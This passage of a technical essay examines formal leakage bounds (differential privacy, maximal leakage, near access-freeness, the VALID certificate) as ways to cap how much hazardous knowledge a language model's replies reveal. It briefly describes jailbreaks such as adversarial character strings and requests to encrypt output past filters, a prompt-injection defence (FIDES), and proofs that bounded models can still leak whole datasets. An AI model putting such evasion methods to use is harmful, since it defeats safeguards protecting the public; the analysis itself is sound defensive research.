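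Dwork and Naor acknowledge that this hint is arguably contrived. They prove that damaging side information exists, not that many people have it. But with hazardous knowledge, the side information can be ordinary. Someone may own a standard handbook, or have nine steps of a ten-step procedure and ask a model about the tenth.

Differential privacy avoids the impossibility result by giving a relative guarantee. Terry Gross may still suffer a disclosure, but it would have been almost as likely if she had stayed out of the database. This guarantee helps her decide whether to take part, but it does little to protect someone at risk from a poison if the recipe would have come out even without one particular document.

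A provider could keep the DP inequality but change the pair of worlds it compares. The Pufferfish privacy framework, for example, lets the designer specify which secrets to protect.

### With and without one document

Differential privacy (DP) for text usually compares a model trained on a document with one trained without it. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete language model with this kind of guarantee. Google used DP throughout the main training of the model, which has 1 billion parameters. The training method clips each example's influence on every update and adds noise. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

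The unit of protection, here a single training sequence, matters as much as ε. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Data preparation also split long documents, so a 10,000-token procedure would fill about ten sequences, each with its own guarantee.

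A bound for one unit does extend to groups. Dwork and Naor give the group bound as exp(εc) for c records and expect it to break down as the group grows. At ε = 2, the bound for seven copies is e^14, or about 1.2 million, before counting the increase in δ. For a fact in 50 sequences, it is e^100, which is too large to protect the fact.

The technical report tested whether the model, given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, would produce the next 50. It found no memorisation in about a million passages. Diwan, Wang and Alabi used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of about 14,500 passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained with the same recipe but without DP. Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's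 training data, so they could not count the repetitions there, but the result fits the guarantee, which is not meant to hide repeated text.

DP training can also prevent a model from learning facts it was meant to learn. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, its counterpart without DP, scored 39.75. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older model on Wikipedia articles about AI topics that were new to it, then asked it to write such articles. An average of 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after training without DP, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before this training.

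In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a DP-trained model learned it. Under the strictest budgets, the model didn't learn the facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. A provider might therefore keep a model from learning a fairly well-documented hazard by adding enough noise. But the noise also affects harmless facts of the same frequency, and the model tends to make up false ones instead of leaving them out.

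### With and without a whole subject

If the dangerous fact is spread over thousands of documents, the provider could compare a model trained on all of them with one trained on none of them. This comparison is closer to what the provider cares about, because removing all the documents also removes the content they share.

The privacy loss per token was small earlier because each document was one of 100 in an average. A whole subject has nothing to be averaged with, so B is 1. Suppose the provider clips the difference between the two models' scores, as InvisibleInk does, and allows ε = 10 for a reply of 500 tokens at temperature 1. Even with the tighter accounting, C can be only about 0.07. Knowledge of the subject could change the odds between any two tokens by at most 16%, so the reply would read almost exactly as if the model had never studied the subject.

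That would protect against the hazard, but a nurse who asked about the same chemicals would also get the answer of a model that lacks the knowledge. If the provider raises C until the nurse gets a useful reply, the bound becomes enormous. Somebody also has to decide what the subject covers, including whether the melting point of an ordinary alloy belongs to it.

### Rival answers to one question

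A narrower comparison is between two worlds that differ in the answer to a specific harmful question, such as whether a process runs at 180 or 200 degrees. The guarantee would require every reply to be about equally likely in both worlds. A conversation about baking bread would add no privacy loss, because the temperature of the process doesn't affect it.

A model that always answers the question correctly has no finite ε, for the same reason that a hospital publishing exact counts has none. Many systems can run at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and the bound of 4C/(Bτ) also becomes infinite. For example, 180 may lead 200 by 0.1 in average score, and replacing one document may put it 0.3 behind. The probability of 180 then falls from 52% to 43% at temperature 1, and from 100% to 0% at temperature zero.

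Random sampling makes the loss finite, but it may still be very large. If the correct answer scores 30 points above its rival, and the lead reverses in the other world, the loss is about 30. Ordinary models don't clip their scores, so the loss has no useful upper bound.

Suppose the provider does enforce a small ε, and there are m possible answers. The model's chance of naming the right one, averaged over the m worlds, can be at most

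e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1).

With ten possible answers and ε = 1, the model can be right at most 23% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 4.4. The hospital could publish an accurate count while hiding Alice because the count hardly depends on her. Here the useful part of the reply is also the secret, so any noise that hides the answer makes the reply just as inaccurate for a legitimate user. The provider would also have to list the dangerous questions and their possible answers in advance.

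### Nearby texts

Some of the earliest work on DP for text compares any two texts and allows a bigger privacy loss the further apart they are. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, give the definition of this metric privacy as

Pr[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ R],

for every set R of outputs, where d is the distance between texts x and x′. Requiring every pair of texts to look equally alike would destroy nearly all meaning, so the distance makes the task more manageable. In a typical system, software converts each word to an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. It adds random noise to the list and replaces the word with one near the new position.

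Mattern and colleagues found several problems. The output has as many words as the input, so its length alone distinguishes a five-word text from a six-word one. Researchers dealt with this by limiting the guarantee to texts of equal length. The loss also adds up over the words, but this is easy to miss because the growth is in the distance d. If d is a sum over words, longer texts are further apart, so the same small ε permits a larger loss. Moving "today" from the start of a sentence to the end may reveal the same habit whether the sentence is short or long, but the distance will probably be greater in the long one.

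The output was also poor. About one word in 13 (7.8%) changed part of speech at ε = 10, and one in six did at ε = 8. Mattern and colleagues proposed paraphrasing whole texts instead.

Later work confirms some of these concerns but still uses the approach. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines how language models can use context to reconstruct text altered by word-level methods, and warns of the dangers of protecting whole documents one word at a time. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) still includes word replacement as a baseline, alongside a paraphrasing method with no formal DP guarantee. Newer systems add noise inside the model or limit the influence of sensitive tokens, but according to *DP-MIND* (2026), existing approaches don't systematically address prompts of a million tokens.

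The main difficulty with hazardous knowledge is that a dangerous text can be close to a harmless one. "Heat to 80 degrees" and "heat to 180 degrees" differ in one number and may have nearly identical embeddings. If each reply used up a budget according to its distance from a harmless version, revealing the critical number would use almost none of it. Dropping the "not" from "do not mix these" reverses the instruction but may also barely move the sentence's embedding. A word-level guarantee doesn't cover this change, because the two sentences have different lengths.

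Changing ε doesn't solve this. Suppose the two temperatures are 0.1 apart and a refusal is 5 away from a full answer. To keep the loss between the refusal and the answer to at most 1, so that they are hard to tell apart, the provider needs ε = 0.2. The loss between the two temperatures is then at most 0.02, so no one can usefully learn from the reply which is right. For a legitimate user to see a hundredfold difference in likelihood between 80 and 180, ε must be at least 46. The bound between the refusal and the full answer is then 230, far above the limit of 1.

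The provider could measure the distance between the numbers themselves, so that 80 and 180 are far apart. This would hide the difference between 178 and 180 but still reveal that the temperature is near 180, which may be all a poisoner needs. This method is more suitable for prices, where a rough figure may be harmless.

Even for prices, implementation details can break the guarantee. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, examined the released code of Preempt, a tool that uses metric privacy to disguise numbers before a prompt goes to a cloud model. The code chooses a range according to the size of the number. An input of 99 can produce an output of 2, but an input of 100 cannot, so no finite ε covers that pair. Metric privacy's rule for adding losses requires a fixed distance, so it doesn't apply here, because the code changes the range from one input to another.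 In tests with invented firms, when Preempt's ε was above 0.5, an attacker who linked 16 prompts about the same figures recovered some of them significantly more often than from a single prompt.

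## A ceiling set by the number of possible replies

A provider can firmly limit what a reply reveals by restricting the number of possible replies. If there are M possible replies, seeing one multiplies anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most M. This limit holds for any model and doesn't require adding noise or comparing neighbouring datasets. M is small for a yes/no answer but astronomically large for ordinary text.

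### Why the limit is M

Let p(s) be the probability that the questioner gives to each possible secret s before the reply. Without a reply, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so the chance of success is max p(s). Let Pr[y | s] be the probability of reply y when the secret is s. A questioner who receives y should guess the secret with the largest p(s) · Pr[y | s]. Adding these up over all M replies gives the chance of being right:

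chance with a reply = Σ_y max_s p(s) · Pr[y | s]

≤ Σ_y max_s p(s) = M · (chance without a reply).

The second line uses only the fact that no probability exceeds 1. The result also makes sense without the algebra, because someone who never sees the reply could pick one of the M possible replies at random and guess as if it had arrived. They would pick the real reply one time in M, so they would be right at least 1/M as often as someone who reads it.

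The proof works for every prior and for any aim that can be scored with non-negative numbers, such as one that gives partial credit for getting a temperature within five degrees. It fails if scores can be negative. When a wrong attempt loses points, the best choice without a reply may be to do nothing and score 0, and no multiple of 0 can limit what a reply is worth.

M has to include the replies that the system would have sent if the secret had been different. Even at temperature zero, when a model gives only one reply to each prompt, M is not 1, because a different secret could have produced a different reply.

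Suppose the secret is a six-digit code and all million codes are equally likely. Asking "Is it 500,000 or higher?" doubles the chance of guessing the code, from one in a million to two in a million. Asking "Is it 123,456?" also doubles the chance. The answer is almost always no, which barely helps, but one time in a million it is yes and reveals the code. The limit of M therefore applies to the chance of success calculated before the reply arrives, and a particular reply can raise the chance by much more.

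### Twenty questions

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of twenty yes/no answers. The same proof applies to the whole sequence as one long reply, so seeing it multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 1,048,576. This holds even if the questioner chooses each question after reading the earlier answers, because that doesn't create any more possible sequences.

The format can also vary from one reply to the next. A yes/no answer followed by a score from 1 to 10 allows at most 2 × 10 = 20 combinations. Measured in bits, each reply adds log₂ M to a running total, so a provider can stop before the total exceeds a hazard budget. The number of possible conversations stays within the limit even if the questioner chooses the formats during the conversation.

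This method can't miss the secret in the two empty replies, R and S XOR R, because it charges one bit for each.

But the limit can be far too high. Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), contrasts two ways of using yes/no questions. Halving the list of possible codes each time identifies any six-digit code within 20 questions. Testing one code at a time leaves only 21 possible outcomes after 20 questions, because either one of the 20 codes matches or none does. The chance of guessing the code is then 21 in a million. The limit of 1,048,576 is almost exact for the first method and about 50,000 times too high for the second.

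### A reply of 500 tokens

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500 possible replies of 500 tokens, which is a 1 followed by 2,500 zeros. A reply of that length can therefore carry at most about 8,300 bits of information.

Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and the questioner sees 16 equally likely options for each. Specifying the whole procedure takes 40 bits, so the chance of guessing it is about one in a trillion. Three tokens of free text have enough possible values to specify it. Since 40 bits are enough to raise the chance of a correct guess to 1, a limit of 8,300 bits does not restrict that chance.

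The ceiling stays high even if we count only the strings a model would normally write. If only two tokens were plausible at each step, a 500-token reply could still carry 500 bits. A questioner can also make strange strings useful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes users who ask a model to encrypt its output, so that a dangerous answer looks like nonsense or harmless text. A filter that judges meaning therefore doesn't reliably reduce the number of messages that can get through.

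*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) instead places a fixed program between the model and the tools it controls. The program passes on only outputs from a permitted set. This limits the information an adversarial prompt can extract in one message to the logarithm of the number of possible results, without requiring any analysis of how the model generates text.

### Refusals and delays

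A refusal is also a possible reply. If a system can answer yes, answer no or refuse, there are up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of twenty replies, instead of about one million. A model that discusses every wrong temperature but refuses to discuss the right one reveals it by refusing. A refusal because the budget has run out adds no new possibilities, since it is as predictable as the hospital's refusal.

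The same applies to anything else the questioner can observe. A yes/no answer that arrives after one of 100 distinguishable delays has 200 possible forms, so it can reveal at most about 7.6 bits. The provider can keep the delay from revealing anything by sending every answer at a fixed time.

Random delays are often less effective than sending data in batches at fixed times. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) studies a remote-login program that sends each keystroke separately, so the timing gives hints about what someone is typing. The paper uses a measure called maximal leakage to compare two defences with the same average delay. Delaying each keystroke at random leaks 2 nats per keystroke on average, while sending keystrokes in batches at fixed times, with a maximum batch size, leaks 1.5. An observer of the batches can learn only how many keystrokes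 each one contains, and longer intervals between batches reduce the leakage further.

Issa and colleagues also show that if a secret can be any real number, publishing it with added noise has infinite maximal leakage. Rounding it to one of M values limits the leakage to log M. Noise still works for the hospital because it only has to hide one patient's effect on a count, not the count itself.

### Min-entropy leakage, g-leakage and maximal leakage

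Several measures of leakage give the same limit. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, the questioner's expected success with the reply divided by their expected success without it.

Smith proposed min-entropy leakage, which uses the chance of guessing the whole secret in one try:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(chance with the reply / chance without it).

Smith introduced min-entropy leakage because mutual information can be lower for the more dangerous of two programs. If the system is deterministic, every secret is equally likely and all M replies are possible, min-entropy leakage is exactly log₂ M, so no smaller limit can hold for every system with M replies. In one of Smith's examples, six people vote at random for one of two candidates, and the election system publishes the number of votes for the first. Because there are seven possible totals, publishing the total raises the chance of guessing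 all six votes correctly from 1/64 to 7/64.

A poisoner may not need the whole secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage, which replaces the chance of a correct guess with a gain function g(s, w), the benefit of guessing w when the secret is s. This function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, a guess at part of it, or a correct answer within several tries. g-leakage is the logarithm of a ratio, the best expected gain after seeing the reply divided by the best expected gain before seeing it.

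The provider often doesn't know what the questioner wants. Issa and colleagues define maximal leakage as the worst case over everything a questioner might try to guess that depends on the secret. They prove that

maximal leakage = log Σ_y max_s Pr[y | s].

The sum has at most M terms, none above 1, so maximal leakage is at most log M. The formula depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely they are. Issa and colleagues credit Braun and colleagues with reaching the same quantity earlier, by taking min-entropy leakage under the worst prior. Issa and colleagues also prove that maximal leakage stays the same if the questioner chooses what to guess after reading the reply, gets several guesses, or wants to maximise any non-negative gain.

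Noise can reduce maximal leakage below log M. If a yes/no answer is correct 75% of the time, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so the answer multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 1.5 instead of 2.

All three measures average over replies, which can hide a reply that reveals much more than the others. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two systems, each with three equally likely secrets and three possible replies. Both systems double the average chance of guessing the secret correctly, from 1/3 to 2/3. Every reply in the first system leaves the questioner 67% sure of the secret, but the second has a reply that appears a sixth of the time and reveals the secret completely.

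Their own measure, pointwise maximal leakage, applies to a single reply y:

pointwise maximal leakage = log max_s (Pr[s | y] / p(s)).

A reply with probability q can multiply the chance of a correct guess by up to 1/q, so rare replies can reveal the most, such as a yes to "Is it 123,456?" The average multiplier over all replies is at most M, so the probability of a multiplier above M/δ is at most δ. If δ is one in a million, this adds about 20 bits to the limit, once for the whole conversation.

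Unlike maximal leakage, this measure depends on the prior, so a provider would need to know or assume what questioners already believe. Recent papers apply it to data with more familiar priors or structure, including *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) and *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026). *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) uses it to study correlated records, which are a problem for DP.

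### What short formats can do

Restricted replies already help protect AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that defends agents against instructions hidden in emails and web pages. A separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and answers the main agent's question. The main agent can require a yes/no answer, a choice from a list or free text, and software enforces the chosen format. A yes/no answer limits the hidden instructions' influence to one bit, so a security policy may allow the agent to act on it but block actions that depend on free text.

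In AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, FIDES stopped every attack when the policies were on. FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. These results come from the whole system, which also tracks where data came from and hides some of it from the main agent. Costa and colleagues' guarantee does not cover timing, message length, or what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions.

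FIDES can remain useful partly because it doesn't need to restrict what people read. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the separate model writes it in free text and the main agent sends it without reading it. A hazard budget can't use this method because it has to restrict what the person reading the reply sees.

The table shows how many replies fit within a budget of 20 bits.

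| Format | Possible replies | Bits per reply | Replies within 20 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Yes, no or refusal | 3 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Choice of 1,000 prewritten articles | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 |
| One token of free text | 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 |
| 500 tokens of free text | 10^2,500 | 8,300 | 0 |

A budget of 20 bits protects a random 128-bit encryption key very well, because at least 108 bits of uncertainty remain. It protects the ten-step procedure less well. The chance of getting every step right is still at most about one in a million, but 20 bits are enough to reveal five of the steps. A single yes/no answer can matter greatly if the only missing detail is whether a process runs at 180 or 200 degrees.

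Prewritten articles can convey the most information of any format in the table, since each can be as long as the provider likes. The 10-bit limit assumes that the questioner already has all 1,000 articles and learns only which one the system chose. Otherwise, the articles can supply missing facts, such as the melting point of the alloy. Glukhov and colleagues note that a pre-approved list prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model less useful. A user with an unusual problem may find no article that covers it.

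Short answers also leave out most of what people want from a language model. A nurse can ask whether a dose is too high, but can't get an explanation or a warning about another drug. A student can learn that step three of a calculation is wrong, but not why. Both have to know what to ask, while an expert poisoner with a good list of possibilities can halve it with each question. The restriction may therefore hinder ordinary users more than the people it is meant to stop.

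The count also doesn't depend on what the reply is about. A 500-token bread recipe is counted as 8,300 bits, the same as a poison recipe of that length, even if the model would have written the same bread recipe without any dangerous knowledge.

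## Comparing each answer with a model that lacks the hazard

A provider can avoid counting the bread recipe as a disclosure of hazardous knowledge by comparing its model with a reference model that it assumes lacks that knowledge. If both models would write the recipe with about the same probability, it counts for almost nothing, but a poison recipe that only the provider's model is likely to write counts for a lot. This comparison gives free text a true worst-case bound, and the bounds add up over a conversation. How useful they are depends on how long the replies are and how good a reference model the provider can find.

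### The bound and why it adds

Let p(y) be the probability that the provider's model gives reply y to a certain prompt, and s(y) the probability that the reference model gives the same reply to the same prompt. The cost of the prompt, in bits, is

k = max over y of log₂( p(y) / s(y) ).

This means that p(y) ≤ 2^k · s(y) for every reply. Now let E be any set of replies, such as all those that give the correct temperature for a dangerous process. Adding the inequality over the replies in E gives

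p(E) ≤ 2^k · s(E).

The bound covers paraphrases, translations and encrypted replies, because E can be any set. Suppose there are 16 plausible temperatures and the reference model can only guess, naming the right one a sixteenth of the time. If the bound for the prompt is 1 bit, the provider's model names the right one at most an eighth of the time.

For a whole conversation, imagine the same questioner talking to each model in turn. The costs add up for the same reason that privacy losses do, even if the questioner chooses every prompt after reading the earlier replies. If the prompts cost k_1, k_2 and so on, then

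Pr[E with the provider's model] ≤ 2^(k_1 + k_2 + …) · Pr[E with the reference model],

where E is now any set of transcripts. It could be all those from which the questioner can work out the full ten-step procedure. If the reference model leaves the questioner guessing, a total cost of 20 bits gives the same limit of about one in a million as 20 yes/no answers.

So a bound of the kind a hazard budget needs exists for free text, and it gives sensible totals when clues combine. Suppose the reference model has learned ordinary metallurgy but nothing about the dangerous process. The reply "40 degrees above the melting point of the alloy" uses 4 bits of the budget if the reference model assigns equal probability to 16 such differences. The reply that gives the melting point uses none, because both models would give it. The total is 4 bits in either order, and the metalworker who asks only about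 the alloy uses none of the budget.

The bound is a one-sided version of differential privacy. DP limits the ratio between two models' reply probabilities in both directions, while this definition only limits how much more often the provider's model can give a reply than the reference model does. If the reference model would give some reply half the time, the provider's model can drop it and double the probability of every other reply, which requires a bound of 1 bit. Under DP, the privacy loss is infinite if one model never gives a reply that the other can give.

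The bound also applies only to the model's replies. A model whose weights contain its entire training set would violate DP, but it can satisfy this definition if it never outputs that data.

### Where the idea came from

The definition comes from copyright law. In the US, someone who alleges infringement has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compares a model, for each copyrighted work, with a "safe" model whose training data excluded that work. A model is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if its output distribution diverges from each safe model's by at most k bits on every prompt. A safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance, so the passage remains very unlikely even after its probability is multiplied by 2^k.

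Vyas and colleagues build such a model by splitting the training data into two halves, with each copyrighted work in only one, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives each reply the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose each model recites a passage from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise behaves like the other. The combined model never recites either passage, and it gives every other reply twice the probability that either model does, a difference of 1 bit.

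This works badly for hazards because taking the smaller probability keeps whatever both models have learned, and a temperature that appears in every textbook on a process will be in both halves of the data. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to a work that appears in m documents by using m + 1 models, at least one of which was not trained on it, but a fact in 1,000 documents would need 1,001 models. It is simpler to remove the whole subject from the data and train one reference model on the rest.

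Copyright protection can also work with a much larger allowance. Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard image training set, until the copies made up about 2% of it. They then generated images from the full model and discarded any whose probability was more than 2^500 times what either half's model gave it, an allowance of 500 bits. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 they sampled afterwards was a copy. They estimate that a safe model would produce an exact copy of such a picture with a probability of around 2^−7680, so even multiplying that by 2^500 leaves essentially no chance. The ten-step procedure is only 40 bits long, so the same allowance would give no protection against a model producing it.

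A more basic difference is that copyright protects a text's wording but not its facts. *Anchored Decoding* pairs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the large model as the remaining budget allows, and carries any unused budget over to later tokens.

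At a setting that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, 53% of the claims in the combined model's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. This is an excellent result for copyright. But most of the extra facts presumably came from the large model, so a budget that blocked most of the copying still let through a lot of knowledge that the safe model lacked. *Anchored Decoding* suggests using the same mechanism to restrict what a model talks about for safety reasons. Keeping facts out would probably require a far smaller budget, and the combined model would then lose much of the large model's accuracy.

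The main version of the method limits only the average divergence between the models. A worst-case version produced somewhat more fluent text for the same reduction in copying but got fewer facts right.

### VALID

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio to keep a chatbot on its subject. Their example is a health service's chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until someone adds a string of strange characters to the request. They want a guarantee that holds whatever the user types.

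Their reference model is a small "guide" model, G, trained only on the permitted subject. The large model, L, writes the replies. The algorithm, called VALID, works like this:

1. Draw a reply y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Calculate log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ), where x is the prompt.
3. If the result is at most kN, send the reply.
4. Otherwise discard it and draw another. After T failures, refuse.

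Here k is an allowance per token, which the provider chooses. If M is the whole system, then for every prompt x and every reply y,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

VALID can send y only if L(y | x), the chance of drawing y on any one try, is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). It makes at most T tries, so the chance that it sends y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). G never receives the prompt, so this bound is the same for every prompt and no jailbreak can raise it.

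Emde and colleagues give an artificial example in which L gives every token a probability of 0.1. G gives each token 0.05 if the text is on the subject and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratios of L to G are 2 and 10, or 1 bit and 3.3 bits per token. An allowance of 2 bits per token accepts the on-subject text and rejects the off-subject text. For a ten-token off-subject reply, with one try, the certificate is 2^20 · 0.01^10, or about 10^−14.

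A jailbreak usually aims to make the model more likely to give a forbidden reply, but here a higher L(y | x) raises the ratio and gets the reply rejected. To avoid rejection, the attacker has to find a prompt under which L is unlikely to give the reply, which means the reply is unlikely to appear at all.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computing, and medical questions. The guide models had 34 million to 184 million parameters, compared with 2 billion to 8 billion for the models they guarded. The text outside the permitted subject came from film reviews, an old Bible, other news topics and general-knowledge questions. With the allowance set so that VALID rejected 10% of legitimate text, 95% of the outside samples in each of the three domains had a certificate below 10^−10.

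A provider would more likely choose the certificate first and then measure how much usefulness is lost. On medical questions, holding every outside sample in the test set to 10^−5 meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. Emde and colleagues also ran PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 questions about medical research, and counted an answer only if L chose correctly and VALID accepted the full written answer. The score fell from 73.4% with no certificate to 66.7% at 10^−5 and 47.7% at 10^−10. With five tries instead of one, VALID wrongly rejected about half as many legitimate replies at the looser allowances, while the bound grew only fivefold.

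Suppose a service covered by these certificates receives ten requests a second, and every request is the best possible attack. A reply with a probability of 10^−5 could appear about once every three hours, while one with a probability of 10^−10 could appear about once every 30 years.

The allowance that filters best does not necessarily give the strongest certificate. On medical questions, an allowance of 5.35 bits per token best separated the two kinds of text, rejecting 99% of outside samples and only 1% of legitimate ones. But a higher allowance makes 2^(kN) larger, so a stricter setting would give a stronger certificate while rejecting more legitimate answers.

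### One string and all its rewordings

VALID's certificate applies to one exact string at a time. If a dangerous reply has 40 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10^12 versions. Even if each version's probability is certified to be at most 10^−10, those limits add up to about 100, which is useless as a bound on the chance of producing any version because no probability exceeds 1.

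Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the certificates for all forbidden replies, because there are too many replies and nobody can describe the full set precisely. Instead, they take the largest certificate in a finite test set.

The bound on events from the start of this section does apply here. If F is the set of forbidden replies of up to N tokens, the chance that VALID sends any of them is at most

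T · 2^(kN) · G(F),

where G(F) is the chance that the guide model writes a forbidden reply of that length. The difficulty is finding G(F). Suppose the provider draws a billion replies from the guide and none is forbidden. That supports a limit of about three in a billion, with 95% confidence. At 2 bits per token and one try, the chance of a forbidden ten-token reply is then at most 0.3%. For 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is already about a trillion, and the limit is useless. A billion samples can't establish a probability as small as the bound needs, so the provider would have to prove it from what the guide has learned.

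The certificate covers forbidden replies but not refusals, which can also reveal a secret. Counting each prompt as either answered or refused adds at most 1 bit per prompt to the total.

### Replies that depend on the question

VALID's certificate holds for every prompt because the guide model never sees the prompt, but this also means that the probability the guide model gives an answer doesn't depend on the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to someone who asks how often a tax report is due, but terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower. The guide model gives it the same probability in both cases.

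For hazards, the equivalent is a cooking assistant that writes "heat it to 180 degrees". A guide model trained on recipes would assign a high probability to this sentence, whatever "it" refers to. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply, so that the guide model can take the subject into account. Their medical tests focused on replies of at least ten tokens, partly because shorter ones were often ambiguous.

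Near access-freeness avoids this by giving the reference model the same prompt. A reference model given the question about the dangerous process wouldn't favor 180 degrees, so the comparison correctly measures how much the reply reveals. But the questioner can now influence the reference model too. Vyas and colleagues consider a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The reference model would print it as well, so the measured amount is close to zero. They regard this as correct, since a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when someone pastes a text into it. It is mostly correct for hazards too, because the questioner already has whatever they typed.

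### Long replies use up the budget

Bits add up across tokens just as they do across prompts. If every token in a reply is twice as likely under the provider's model as under the reference model, each token adds one bit, so a reply of 256 tokens adds 256 bits. Eight such replies total 2,048 bits, enough to exhaust a hazard of 2,000 bits, such as a procedure with 500 settings and 16 options for each. At the same rate, 40 tokens exhaust the ten-step procedure, which has 40 bits.

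In their artificial example, Emde and colleagues assume a ratio of 2 for harmless text on the permitted subject. The ratio reflects every difference between the models, including grammar, vocabulary and general competence, and most of these are unrelated to danger. With VALID, it also reflects anything the reply takes from the prompt, such as a patient's age, because the guide model cannot predict it.

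A better reference model would lower the divergence, but even two very similar models differ. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on separate parts of one collection of web text and measured the combined model's divergence from them per token. The average was 0.508 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for models with 350 million. The table shows how long a reply can be at these rates before its total divergence equals the size of the hazard.

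| Comparison | Bits per token | Tokens to reach 40 bits | Tokens to reach 2,000 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two similar models, 350 million parameters | 0.228 | 175 | 8,800 |
| Two similar models, 125 million parameters | 0.508 | 79 | 3,900 |
| Twice as likely at every token | 1 | 40 | 2,000 |
| VALID's best filter for medical text | 5.35 | 7 | 370 |

The first two rows are averages over ordinary text, so someone who chose prompts carefully could probably reach the limit sooner. The trend with size is encouraging, although Vyas and colleagues say it needs checking on larger models.

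For copyright, an allowance that grows with length does little harm. In the 350-million-parameter experiment, a typical token carried about 3.2 bits of information, so each additional token makes reproducing a passage by accident about 9 times less likely. The allowance grows by a factor of only 1.17 per token, so longer passages are safer. A hazard doesn't grow with the reply in this way. The ten-step procedure is worth 40 bits whether the model sets it out in a short list or in a three-page explanation, but the allowance for the three-page explanation is far larger.

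### Recovering a whole dataset from a bounded model

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy a limit of k bits on every prompt and still reveal its entire training set.

The proof uses a reference model that answers every prompt with k random bits, so its answers reveal nothing about the training data. The other model answers prompt 1 with the first k bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the next k bits, and so on. It gives each of these answers with probability 1, while the reference model gives the same string with probability 2^−k, so the divergence between the two models is exactly k bits on each prompt. With k = 10, a questioner can extract a dataset of one million bits in 100,000 prompts.

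Making k very small only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model answers with a single bit that is correct 53.6% of the time. A questioner who asks about a thousand times and takes the majority answer can be 99% sure of that bit and then move on to the next.

Cohen concludes that the k-NAF guarantee does not compose over many queries. This is consistent with the rule for adding the bits from each prompt. In the first example, 100,000 prompts at 10 bits each add up to one million bits. The reference model would produce the dataset by chance with probability 2^−1,000,000, and multiplying this by 2^1,000,000 gives a bound of 1, which does not rule out the model outputting the whole dataset. Near access-freeness limits the bits for each prompt but not the number of prompts, so a hazard budget would need a cap on the total bits.

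Another of Cohen's theorems concerns a single prompt. The method that takes the smaller of two models' probabilities has no fixed k, because k depends on how much those probabilities differ for each prompt. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in a copyrighted work without quoting it. The model trained on the work always outputs it, so every other reply has probability zero under that model. The other model gives the work a probability of 2^−1000. The work is then the only reply with a nonzero probability under both models, and after rescaling, the combined model always outputs it. For this prompt, k is about 1,000 bits, but the method sends the reply anyway. A provider would have to enforce its limit on k before answering.

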